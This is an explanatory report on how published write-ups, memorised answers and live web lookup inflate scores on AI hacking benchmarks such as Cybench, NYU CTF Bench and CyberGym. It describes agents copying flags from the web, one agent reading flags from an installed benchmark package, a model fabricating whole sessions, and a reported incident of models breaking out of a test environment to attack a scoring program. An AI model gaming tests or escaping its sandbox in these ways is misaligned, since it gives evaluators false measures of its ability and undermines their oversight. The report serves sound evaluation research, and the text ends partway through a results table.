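# How publication and training-data contamination weaken benchmarks of AI hacking ability

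## How a hacking benchmark works and what publication changes

A hacking benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that require an AI system to find or exploit weaknesses in software, plus a rule for scoring each attempt. AI developers report benchmark scores when they release a model, and governments run the benchmarks too, because a model that can break into computers could do a lot of damage if misused. The system being tested is usually an agent, which is a language model that can run commands and read the results. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, budget and instructions.

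People treat a benchmark score as evidence of how the agent would perform against a target it has never seen. This is valid only if the tasks are new to the model, and hacking tasks do not stay new for long. The puzzles come from competitions whose players publish their solutions afterwards, and the real vulnerabilities come from public records of flaws that have already been fixed.

### What the tasks look like

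Capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) are security puzzles, usually from competitions for human hackers. The player attacks a deliberately weak program or analyzes a file to find a hidden string, called the flag, and an attempt is marked correct if the submitted string matches the flag on record. In 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own test records and found that agents often tried to guess the flags in Cybench, a set of 40 CTF challenges, but never succeeded. A correct flag is therefore good evidence that somebody solved the puzzle, but weaker evidence that the agent did, because the agent could have copied the flag from a web page. This means the pass rate, which is the share of tasks marked correct regardless of how the agent got the flag, can differ from the verified solve rate, which is the share for which the record of the run shows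 a real solution.

CTFs also test a fairly narrow range of skills. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hackers or Hallucinators?* that a typical challenge runs one service in one container, so success demonstrates command of a particular technique but reveals little about the ability to plan a whole attack.

Other benchmarks use real vulnerabilities. A CVE is the public identifier given to a disclosed software vulnerability, and in a CVE task, the agent must either reproduce the vulnerability or exploit it. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 reproduction tasks from 188 software projects. The agent gets the source code from before the patch and a short description of the vulnerability, and must write a proof of concept, an input that triggers the vulnerability without necessarily giving an attacker control. The scoring program runs this input on two builds,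 one from just before the patch and one from just after, both with built-in checks that crash the program when it misuses memory. The attempt counts if only the old build crashes, which ties the crash to the vulnerability that the patch removed.

CVE-Bench, a set of 40 CVEs from 2023 and 2024, requires an exploit, which is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to gain something the system should forbid. The scoring program checks the target server for a specified effect, such as a new file. CAISI found that several models had produced the effect without using the intended vulnerability. Keeping the tasks secret would not fix this flaw in the scoring rule.

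Simulated networks are the most elaborate kind of test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one called "The Last Ones", in which the agent has to steal data from a protected database inside a mock corporate network. The attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, and the score rises with each milestone the agent reaches. An agent that stops just short of the database therefore scores far higher than one that never got into the network, whereas a CTF would give both a zero. Because such networks are expensive to build, a benchmark of this kind has few items, and each one that leaks compromises a larger share of the test.

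### Why the answers are public

After a competition ends, players and organisers publish write-ups that explain how they solved a challenge. Many of the Cybench challenges have one. People in the field use write-ups to teach each other. Peng and colleagues list several hacking agents that consult a library of CTF write-ups, or of articles about practice machines, during an attack. They also mention a research team that excluded every machine from Hack The Box, a training platform, because so many solutions were already online.

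Real vulnerabilities, by contrast, become public because a program's users need to know that they should update it. People who find a vulnerability usually tell the maintainers privately, give them time to fix it, and then publish it. Much of this process is now automated. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs with random inputs, has found over 13,000 vulnerabilities since 2016. For each one, it produces an input that triggers the fault, reports the fault to the developers, and keeps checking until it is fixed. Wang, Shi and colleagues took all of CyberGym's vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz.

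The patch itself shows where the fault was, because it lists the lines that were changed to fix it. Attackers have worked backwards from patches for decades, hoping to break into machines whose owners have not updated yet. A benchmark designer who needs a fault that certainly exists, with a repair to check the agent's answer against, will nearly always find one in the same public record that a model's training data came from.

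### Four ways a public task loses its value

Training-data contamination occurs when a model's training data includes benchmark tasks or their solutions. In the plainest case, the model repeats the answer. Peng and colleagues cite tests of EnIGMA, a CTF-solving agent, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up an entire session, including commands and file contents, without touching the test machine. On InterCode-CTF, a set of older challenges, up to 38.4% of runs contained such passages, and the rate of leaked solutions was 14.1%. Peng and colleagues regard the behaviour as unreliable and say it occurred on tasks the model found hard. Contamination can also be much harder to see, as when a model works through a task properly but starts in the right place because it has read about that fault before.

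Solution lookup, which CAISI calls solution contamination, means finding a published or exposed answer during the test. It does not depend on the training data, so it can affect a benchmark newer than the model. It also does not always require an internet connection. CAISI once discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file left within reach. Cutting network access is still the main defence against lookup on the web, but it can fail. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) discusses an incident in July 2026 in which models taking a hacking benchmark broke out of their test environment and into other organisations' systems. OpenAI, which ran the test, at first reported that the models had reached an answer key, but independent investigators concluded that the attack targeted the scoring program.

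A developer may also deliberately train a model on tasks of the same type. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that CTF platforms are now used both to test models and to train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward. Whether this training undermines the test is harder to judge than whether contamination does, because human competitors also train on old challenges and their skill is still considered real. The score misleads only to the extent that the model has learned habits that work only on CTFs, and the survey argues that a pass-or-fail result cannot distinguish those habits from general hacking skill.

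Models may also simply get better. Once the best ones solve nearly every task, the benchmark is saturated, meaning it can no longer rank them, though it still gives some information about weaker models. Cybench has reached this point, with near-perfect scores.

Keeping a test set private, with its tasks and solutions withheld from the public, solves only part of the problem. Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five kinds by the remedy each defeats, and a private test set prevents one of them, the inclusion of test items in training data. If the private tasks are based on published CVEs, a model may still have been trained on the advisories and patches, and Angulo and colleagues name cybersecurity among the fields where this is endemic. Privacy also only partly prevents lookup. An agent can't download a solution key that was never online, but with web access it can read the advisory,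 and it can find a flag left in the test machine whether or not the task is public.

Tasks that are original as well as secret work better, because a model can't have read the solutions in training or look them up outside the test machine. Developers can still train on similar tasks, though, and the tasks still saturate as models improve.

Readers of a published score can seldom tell which of these routes the tester closed. Angulo and colleagues had two outsiders code 38 documents reporting AI test results in various fields. Only 5% fully addressed direct contamination, and none dealt with all five kinds of contamination. The coders often disagreed, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the shortfall is too large for their disagreements to explain.

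### What exposure can add to a score

A small model shows how the pieces fit together. It is an illustration and does not come from data. Let p be the success rate on unseen tasks, e the share of tasks that the model met in training, and r the chance that having met a task turns a failure into a success. Then

observed score = p + e · r · (1 − p)

The term (1 − p) appears because exposure can only help on tasks the model would otherwise have failed. If p = 0.30, e = 0.6 and r = 0.4, the model would fail 70% of the tasks without exposure. It has seen 60% of those in training, which is 42% of the whole set, and exposure lets it solve 40% of the tasks it has seen, which adds 0.168 to the score. The observed score is 0.468, which is 56% higher than the true rate.

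With the same exposure, the addition is 0.096 at p = 0.60 and only 0.024 at p = 0.90. The inflation shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1 because strong models have few failures left for exposure to turn into successes. It still matters for strong models, because exposure removes the same 24% of failures at every level of p, and near the top of the scale those last few failures are all that distinguishes one leading model from another. The inflation is also much harder to notice when p is high. At p = 0.30 the model solves 58% of the tasks it has seen and 30% of the others, which is an obvious gap. At p = 0.90 it solves 94% and 90%, a difference of fewer than two tasks on a 40-task benchmark.

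The formula also shows how scores can rise without any gain in ability. Suppose one model finished training before a benchmark came out and scores 0.30. Its successor is no more capable but was trained on the write-ups, and scores 0.468. Because the score alone cannot determine three unknowns, an observer could not distinguish this increase from a large, real gain in hacking ability.

The model makes two important simplifications. It treats exposure as unrelated to difficulty, although famous challenges attract more write-ups and may be easier or harder than the rest. It also uses a single r for every kind of exposure, although a memorised flag helps far more than a half-remembered article about the same type of bug. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced an effect of roughly this size in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*. They trained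 a small model on ordinary material plus half of the questions from six maths and science benchmarks, with worked answers. It averaged 47.23%, against 38.41% for the same model trained without the leaked questions.

### How testers look for exposure, and what they miss

The obvious check is a text-overlap search, which scans the training data for runs of words that also occur in the test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests treating a task as suspect when matching eight-word sequences cover more than 80% of it. Outsiders can rarely run this search because developers seldom release their training data. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), the studies that had the data used different sequence lengths, so their results cannot be compared. The search also misses reworded test items. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on paraphrased items raised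 a fairly small model to GPT-4's level on the test, while overlap filters failed to detect the paraphrases.

CyberGym shows how easily this could happen by accident in hacking benchmarks. Its designers had GPT-4.1 write the task descriptions by rephrasing the notes that programmers attached to their patches. A search for a task's wording could miss the original note, even though the note contains the same information and sits next to the patch.

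A canary string is a unique marker that the designer places in the benchmark files. Developers can exclude any document that contains it from training, and testers can later check whether a model can complete the string, which would mean that the model was trained on the files. Peng and colleagues report that the security company XBOW put one in its set of 104 commissioned challenges. The marker protects only the copies that contain it. Competitors who write up a challenge on a blog have no reason to include the canary, and their write-ups are what weaken the benchmark. Filtering also depends on developers choosing to do it.

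Recall probes test the model directly for exposure to a task. The tester provides a fragment of the task, perhaps only its number, and asks for details that appear only in the original. A correct answer is strong evidence that the task was in the training data. A failed probe proves very little, because a model can benefit from text it cannot reproduce.

Statistical versions of the same idea check whether a text is suspiciously predictable to the model. Min-K% Prob, for example, averages the probabilities that the model assigned to the least expected words in a passage. If even those are high, the model has probably seen the passage. Wang, Li and colleagues tried ten such methods on models they had contaminated themselves, using a scale on which 50% is chance and 100% is perfect detection. Several of the simpler methods averaged around 73%, and one that assumes access to data like the training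 data reached 89%. Every method did worse after a short round of reinforcement learning, but contamination still raised test scores: the contaminated model got 45.55%, against 40.53% for a clean model with the same later training. When the researchers took models that already reasoned well and trained them on the leaked questions and worked reasoning as the last step, most methods did little better than chance. The experiments used small models and mostly maths questions, but reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training for the models tested on hacking benchmarks, so a clean result from these methods deserves little confidence.

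Testers can also alter the tasks and see whether the score drops. Changing the flag in a CTF is enough to detect a model that remembers the old flag, but not one that remembers the steps for finding it. Peng and colleagues raise the same objection to a benchmark whose designers removed identifying names from its software, because a model that no longer recognises the program by name may still know how the attack works. Heavier changes risk making the tasks harder in themselves, which could lower the score even of a model that had never seen the originals. Angulo and colleagues recommend fixing the list of changes before scoring anything and publishing the results for both versions. They would treat a drop as evidence, but not proof, that the model had been exposed to the original tasks.

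The remaining method compares tasks dated before and after the training cutoff, the date after which a model's training data is said to contain nothing. Higher scores on the older tasks suggest exposure. The comparison can overturn a conclusion, as Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, found with techniques for improving AI-written code. On HumanEval+, an old coding benchmark that is probably contaminated, nearly every technique seemed to make the strongest models less accurate, one of them by up to 9.94 points. On programming contests held after the cutoffs, no technique made a difference beyond the margin of error. (HumanEval+ is also close to its ceiling, so contamination may not be the whole story.)

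Comparing a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff has several weaknesses. Developers report their own cutoffs, and outsiders cannot verify them. Newer vulnerabilities may be harder or easier than older ones. A benchmark can also run out of later tasks. CyberGym's tasks end in April 2025, so it has no unseen tasks to compare for a model whose training data extends past that month. The comparison also cannot detect whether a model looks up answers during the test, because lookup works equally well on tasks of any date.

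*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of these problems, concludes that no single method covers every type of contamination and that none can prove a benchmark will stay clean. A positive finding therefore shows only the minimum extent of contamination, and a negative finding does not rule it out.

### The SWE-bench Verified audit

Testers outside a company usually have only indirect evidence of contamination. In February 2026, OpenAI published direct evidence about its own model and two competitors' models in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified tests coding rather than hacking, but it draws on the same sort of material as a CVE benchmark. Each of its 500 tasks is a bug that developers have since fixed in an open-source Python project. The model sees the original bug report and the unfixed code, and hidden tests check its fix.

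OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not ask for. The parameter still appeared in the model's written reasoning, along with the name of the software release that had introduced it.

OpenAI then built an automated test of whether models could recall the tasks. GPT-5 received each task with its solution and had up to 15 turns to get task details from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. One judge model graded how much new information each reply revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer in its questions, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. For at least some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the task. Gemini did so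 when given little more than the task number, and Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

This proves that exposure happened but not how much, since OpenAI gave no count of the tasks that each model could recite and printed only the most striking examples. OpenAI says that models did better on tasks they had seen, and the other half of its audit suggests why. Reviewers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model kept failing and found that 59.4% had serious faults, mostly tests that reject correct repairs for lacking a detail missing from the task description. A model that remembers the original repair passes such a task even though a capable programmer would fail it. In the formula, a badly written test lowers p and raises r.

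About 82 of the benchmark's tasks, or 16%, are faulty, so a model without inside knowledge should score no higher than the mid-80s. By 1 September 2026, the leading system had reached 97.00%, according to Kadam. Even if all 15 of its failures were on faulty tasks, it passed about 67 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass. Better models may be better at guessing what a test checks for, but memory is the more natural explanation for many of these passes.

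OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement after finding fewer and milder signs of contamination there. But it later audited SWE-bench Pro as well and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

For CVE tasks the parallel is close but imperfect. A memorised patch is the answer to a SWE-bench Verified task, whereas a CyberGym task requires an input that crashes the old build, and the patch shows only where the vulnerability is. Wang, Shi and colleagues even include a setting in which the agent receives the patch and still has to construct the input. A remembered patch should therefore help less than a remembered flag, unless the triggering input that OSS-Fuzz produced is also in the training data.

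## NYU CTF Bench compared with live competitions

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified did not determine how much exposure adds to a score. One way to measure this is to test the same agents on old and new challenges. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) did so using NYU CTF Bench, a public benchmark, and five live competitions held in the summer of 2025. On average, the agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the new ones.

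Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024) built *NYU CTF Bench* from CSAW, an annual competition run by New York University. They collected 568 challenges and kept 200, dating from 2017 to 2023, after checking by hand that each one still worked. They published everything, including a file for each challenge that contains the flag. The harness shows the agent only what a human competitor would have received, but an agent with internet access can find the other files.

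NYU CTF Bench was very hard for models when it came out. GPT-4 did best of the first five tested, and its category scores work out to 10 of 200 challenges solved, with five attempts at each. Shao and colleagues also compared the models with human teams. Claude 3 beat the median team in the 2022 finals but scored nothing in either 2023 round. Contamination would produce this pattern if only the older write-ups had reached its training data. But GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern, scoring only in the 2023 qualifiers, and a few more or fewer solves would have changed both results.

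### How six agents can share one team

Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all outdated by the time the study appeared. They ran each model in two harnesses, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, for a total of six agents. In D-CIPHER, one copy of the model plans the attack and another carries it out. Giving each agent its own account would have put six artificial teams on the public scoreboard. If the agents had shared one account, the platform would have marked a challenge as solved for all six as soon as one solved it, and the other five could no longer have tried it.

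CTFusion avoids both problems with a proxy, a program that relays messages between the agents and the competition's server. Each agent requests a challenge, works on it in its own isolated container, and sends any flag it finds to the proxy. If no agent has solved that challenge yet, the proxy sends the flag to the server to be checked. Once the proxy has a correct flag, it checks later submissions for that challenge itself. It returns each result only to the agent that submitted the flag and keeps a separate list of solved challenges for each agent, so one agent's success doesn't help the others.

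The organisers see the six agents as one team that solves each challenge at most once. Because the agents pool their work, the team can rank higher than any of them would alone, but one extra team makes little difference in a field of about 1,000, the size of the field in two of the five competitions.

The proxy works with CTFd, an open-source platform that hosted at least 45 of the 192 online competitions listed for January to August 2025. Lee and colleagues picked CubeCTF, UIUCTF, WWCTF, SekaiCTF and ScriptCTF, all held in July and August. The models' stated training cutoffs run from April 2024 to early 2025, so their training data should not include the live challenges, but could include write-ups of the old ones.

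### The gap and its possible causes

Each agent had three attempts at a challenge, with about $3 of model usage per attempt, and a challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. For the old set, Lee and colleagues started with 210 challenges and kept 180. They excluded four that they had used while developing CTFusion and 26 others that had faults such as missing files.

| Model | Harness | NYU CTF Bench | Live competitions |
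|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 19.4% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 17.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 12.8% | 5.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 12.2% | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 10.6% | 5.1% |

Every agent did at least twice as well on the old set, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The live percentages are consistent with a total of 176 challenges. If that total is right, the six agents together succeeded in 66 of 1,056 attempts on the live challenges, compared with 156 of 1,080 on the old set. Their results are not independent because they all faced the same challenges, but the gap is still about 2.6 standard errors if each challenge counts only once.

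Averaged over the two harnesses, GPT-4.1 came first, Gemini second and Claude third on both the benchmark and the live competitions. If that held generally, buyers and governments could still use a contaminated benchmark to identify the best model, even if every score were too high. But the evidence is weak, because the three models made only 26, 22 and 18 live solves out of a possible 352 each, and three models would fall into the same order by chance one time in six. Within D-CIPHER the order changed, with Gemini ahead of GPT-4.1 in the live events.

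The live challenges may simply have been harder. To check, Lee and colleagues compared the weights that CTFtime, a website that tracks competitions, assigns to each event based on who took part, how they placed and how the community voted. The CSAW rounds average 31.6 and the live events 39.6. Lee and colleagues call the two groups "broadly comparable", but the live events' higher average suggests they may have been harder, which would help explain the gap.

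The live average combines two events with high weights, UIUCTF (69) and SekaiCTF (55), and three with weights of about 25, below the CSAW average. Even if all 66 live solves had come from those three lighter events, which had about 108 challenges, the agents' success rate there would be only 10.2%. The real rate must be lower, because every agent solved something at UIUCTF. Event weight therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, although with so few challenges the difference between 10.2% and 14.4% could be chance.

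A weight also reflects how hard a whole event is for humans, and agents may find different things hard. In Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), experienced players say that writing a challenge increasingly means anticipating what the next model will be able to do. If the organisers of the 2025 events were already doing this, their challenges would be unusually hard for agents, and the weights wouldn't reflect it.

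If the two sets were equally difficult, a little contamination would be enough to produce the gap. With a true rate of 6.25% and an observed rate of 14.4%, the formula from the previous section gives e · r = 0.087, so exposure would only have to turn about 9% of failures into successes.

### Searching for answers and remembering them

Lee and colleagues also tested solution lookup, which they call cheating. They gave D-CIPHER a web search tool and told it to start every challenge with a search. Its score on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. In the logs, they found 71 attempts to use an existing solution. The agent copied the flag from an outside source in 63 of these and followed a write-up in the other eight. One agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contains all the flags, and read the one it needed.

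Across the three models, the percentages correspond to 68 and 130 solves out of 540. The gain of 62 is close to the number of copied flags, which suggests that copying accounts for most of it. The match is approximate because the agent could try to copy the same flag more than once.

Searching the web is a normal part of these competitions, and some of the agent's searches were legitimate. In one case Lee and colleagues describe in detail, the agent read general tutorials and then worked out the attack by analysing the program. However, at least one of the prompts told the agent to research "techniques and solutions", which steers it towards write-ups more than a search tool alone would. The jump to 24.07% therefore shows how much lookup can raise the score when nobody prevents it, and a prompt that encouraged searching less strongly might produce a smaller increase. CAISI also found agents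 looking up answers on Cybench, although it hadn't asked them to start with a search.

The researchers found these cases by reading the logs. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that *CTFusion*'s headline averages can't show whether an agent earned a solve or copied it.

The agents in the main comparison had no search tool, so looking up solutions probably explains little of the gap between 14.4% and 6.3%. Memory is a more likely explanation, and Lee and colleagues tried to isolate its effect by adding an instruction to D-CIPHER's prompt: "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment." GPT-4.1 fell from 26 solves to 17 and Gemini from 23 to 18, out of 180 each. The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no longer available. The two models' combined solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, a relative drop of 29%, which Lee and colleagues attribute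 largely to contamination.

This is weak evidence, because the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors if the runs are treated as independent. Both versions faced the same challenges, so a paired comparison would be more informative. The totals are consistent with 14 solves lost and none gained, which would be hard to attribute to chance, but also with 40 lost and 26 gained, which chance could explain.

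The instruction's wording is a bigger problem because everything a model knows about hacking is pre-trained knowledge, including how common ciphers fail and how to use a debugger. A model that took the instruction literally would give up legitimate skill along with any remembered answers. A model could also keep using what it remembers, since nobody knows how well models can ignore a memory on request. One control would be to give the same instruction on live challenges, which have no answers to remember. Any drop in performance there would have to come from lost skill or some other effect of the prompt.

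Even with the instruction, the two models solved 9.7% of the old challenges and 5.4% of the live ones in the same harness. Either memorized material was still helping the models, or the live challenges were harder, or both.

Lee and colleagues call their analysis of the gap suggestive rather than conclusive, and say they cannot separate difficulty from contamination without access to the training data. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other models, harnesses, budgets or kinds of competition. Their conclusion, however, states without qualification that static benchmarks inflate success rates. The logs justify that claim for lookup. For training-data contamination it is a reasonable guess, given how long the write-ups had been online, but the experiments are consistent with contamination explaining anywhere from a small part of the gap to nearly all of it.

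### What live testing costs

A live challenge is new only until the competition ends and people publish write-ups. A model released a month later can't be tested under the same conditions, so a fair comparison between two models requires entering both in the competition while it is running. Lee and colleagues could not repeat their live runs often enough to calculate reliable margins of error.

A live competition also can't be rerun to correct a mistake. Claude started late in a 2025 competition on the Hack The Box platform, so Anthropic could only estimate where it would have finished had it started on time. By plotting Claude's results without the delay, Anthropic estimated that it would have placed 22nd out of 161 teams.

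Testers can rerun a fixed set of challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reused challenges from an earlier RAND study in which people had struggled even with AI assistance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 solved each of them in under an hour. Because the challenges were the same, a change in difficulty cannot explain the improvement.

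Comparing one year's competition with the next does not show why results changed. In Hack The Box's Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, two teams completed every challenge in 2024, three in 2025 and fifteen in 2026. The challenges, the competing teams and the tools all changed over the same period, and Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that their effects cannot be separated using the data.

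Researchers can avoid some of these limits by writing their own challenges. For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) prepared 17 challenges for a 24-hour campus event and ran 12 agents on them alongside the human teams. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 12 of the 17 in a company's proprietary harness, 11 in Claude Code, 7 in a harness from NYU and 3 in the one from Cybench. The two weaker harnesses restricted the model to custom or fixed tools, while the stronger ones let it install whatever it needed.

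Changing only the harness quadrupled the score on the same unpublished challenges, a larger effect than the gap in *CTFusion*. Scores from an old benchmark and a live event are comparable only if the harness stays the same, as it did in *CTFusion*. Tang and colleagues plan to release their challenges, which can then no longer be used as unseen tasks.

### Live results with newer models

The live rate of 6.3% was low even for 2025. That spring, the best agent at Cyber Apocalypse, a large competition, solved 20 of 62 challenges, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*. At a smaller event, four of the seven agents solved 19 of 20, according to Shapira's *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (2026). The teams at these events built their own agents and weren't bound by the $3 limit. In *CTFusion*'s runs on the old benchmark, 45% of failed attempts ended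 because the money ran out and another 30% because a program hung.

By early 2026, AI models could readily solve new challenges of easy to medium difficulty. At BSidesSF 2026, 16 of 688 teams solved everything, and Include Security reports that the top ten had fully automated the work. Its own entrant gave Claude Opus 4.6 a one-line prompt for each challenge and occasional steering, and the model could solve nearly all of them. He had come fifth playing alone in 2025, and estimated that he would have come about 75th in 2026 without a model. No write-ups of these challenges existed yet, so memorised solutions can't explain the result, although Include Security notes that easier challenges are often small variations on published ones.

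Models have also done well at harder competitions. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid et al., 2026) reports that models solved almost all the binary exploitation challenges, which involve attacking compiled programs, in the 2026 qualifiers of DiceCTF, a top-tier competition. At Insomni'hack, the leading team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. The other three included a video game on a physical console and a task that required deceiving the organisers in person.

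Results at other events are more mixed. The first AI entrant in the finals of Codegate, a South Korean competition, came 18th in the general division in July 2026 (유, 2026, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*). claw-stack's *24 Hours, 40 Challenges* reports that the team's agents solved 40 of 44 challenges at BearcatCTF after being left unattended for 24 hours, but this is the developers' own account. Include Security wrote in April 2026 that agents still could not solve most challenges at DEF CON and hxp, two of the hardest competitions, but its DEF CON evidence dates from August 2025 and may well be out of date.

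A high placing is also weaker evidence than it used to be of how agents compare with people, because most competitions don't separate AI-assisted teams from human-only ones. At Hack The Box's 2026 event, 17 of the top 25 teams had agents, so an agent that finishes tenth there may mainly have beaten other agents. Hack The Box did run a controlled comparison in November 2025, in which both kinds of team faced the same 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports that the AI-assisted teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

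These live results can't be compared directly with current scores on NYU CTF Bench either, because the harness, the amount of human help and the difficulty all differed, and any of these could affect scores more than contamination does. Shapira cites an April 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 118 of the 200 challenges, or 59%, in an extended version of D-CIPHER. Its close successor, Opus 4.6, could solve nearly everything at BSidesSF. The differences in setup and difficulty could explain why the newer challenges appear easier than ones whose answers had been public for years, the reverse of what *CTFusion* found. In the same April study, changing the operating system and toolkit raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 42.5% to 52%, a larger difference than *CTFusion* found between old and live challenges. None of the 2026 competitions repeated Lee and colleagues' comparison of the same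 agents, on the same budget, on old and new challenges, so they don't show how much publication now adds to a score on NYU CTF Bench.

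## Cybench from its 2024 release to near-perfect scores

When agents do worse on new challenges than on old ones, the new challenges may just be harder. Researchers can avoid this problem by using one fixed set of challenges and reading the run logs to see where each flag came from. They have done this repeatedly with Cybench's 40 challenges. The best model solved seven of them in 2024, and Anthropic's models now solve nearly all the ones they attempt. Agents do look up Cybench answers, sometimes on a large scale, but the strongest models can solve most of the challenges without doing so.

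### How long the tasks stayed new

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) built *Cybench* from four professional-level competitions because they wanted harder tasks than the school and university puzzles in earlier benchmarks. Their announcement post lists 17 tasks from a Hack The Box event, 12 from SekaiCTF, nine from GlacierCTF and two from HKCert. They measured each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it during the competition. These times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

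Cybench also drew its tasks from recent competitions, held between 2022 and March 2024, to reduce the chance that models had trained on the answers. This helped with seven of the eight models tested, because nearly half the tasks were newer than those models' training cutoffs. Almost all of the seven models' successes were on the newer tasks. The eighth model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a cutoff of April 2024, after the last competition. It also got the best score, 17.5%, or seven tasks against GPT-4o's five. A two-task lead is not evidence of contamination, but the later cutoff meant that the top model had no tasks guaranteed to be unseen, even when the benchmark was new.

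Cybench's answers were easy to find from the start. The competition organisers had already published write-ups, and Zhang and colleagues added a solution script to every task to prove that it could be solved. In 2024 this made little difference to models' scores. Counting the best of three attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved eight tasks with a web search tool and seven without it, while GPT-4o solved six with the tool and seven without. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

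### Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has used Cybench in several of its system cards, which developers publish with new models to describe the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. According to AI World, the scores of Anthropic's models rose from about 17% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet through the 60s, 70s and 90s with successive versions of Claude Opus 4.

In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic said it used Cybench for general coverage, alongside harder challenges developed with outside experts. It counted a task as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. This is generous, because a model with only a 10% chance on each independent attempt would succeed at least once 96% of the time. Opus 4.6 scored close to 100%, and Anthropic called the benchmark saturated.

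According to *claude mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview attempted 35 of the Cybench tasks ten times each and succeeded every time. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was "no longer sufficiently informative" about the best models.

These are pass rates, however, so they could include runs in which the model looked up the flag. Anthropic lists a code editor, a terminal and standard hacking tools in the test environment for Opus 4.6, but doesn't state whether the model could reach the internet. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) reviewed the system cards or technical reports of seven developers. Four of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) test hacking ability, but none of the four reported checking those tests for cheating. Anthropic did check the coding tests for Claude Opus 4.7 and excluded the runs in which the model had cheated.

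### CAISI's search of its old records

CAISI was the first to look for cheating on Cybench specifically. In late 2025 it had a language model search the records of its past tests for suspicious behaviour, and people then checked every case where cheating seemed to have worked. CAISI found four Cybench runs in which the agent solved the task by finding the answer online, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, an earlier OpenAI model. It found no such runs by other models. The flag that agents found in a configuration file was a separate problem.

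Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up the audit for CAISI, reported successful cheating in at least 0.3% of the Cybench runs. If the four lookups make up all of that 0.3%, CAISI searched between 1,100 and 1,600 runs. Many of the runs used older models such as GPT-4o, which failed most of the tasks whether or not they tried to cheat.

CAISI acknowledges in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that its prompt never told the agents not to search for flags or walkthroughs, so they hadn't disobeyed instructions. It has since added rules to its prompts and decided to limit internet access in hacking tests to installing software and visiting approved sites. It chose not to cut off the internet completely because agents also use it legitimately, for example to read documentation or look up the factors of a large number in a public database.

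### Dreadnode's test with web search

In July 2026, Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode reported an experiment to measure directly how often models look up solutions. They gave 23 Cybench tasks to 22 models from seven developers, along with tools for searching the web and reading pages. Each model attempted each task once under each of three prompts, with a limit of 30 minutes or 1,000 steps per attempt. The first prompt had no rule about cheating. The second, called standard, told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the flag or the solution. The third, called severe, added that the evaluators were monitoring the run, listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

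Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every transcript and marked any cheating. Because it tended to miss evidence in long transcripts, a second program scanned for suspicious searches and commands. Sonnet reviewed the cases where the two disagreed, and a person decided any that were still unresolved. Searching for the particular challenge or its write-up counted as cheating, even if the search returned nothing, but searching for a general technique was allowed.

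| Prompt | Tasks passed | Passed without cheating | Pass rate | Clean rate | Runs with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 210 of 506 | 132 | 41.5% | 26.1% | 33.0% |
| Standard warning | 204 of 483 | 174 | 42.2% | 36.0% | 18.6% |
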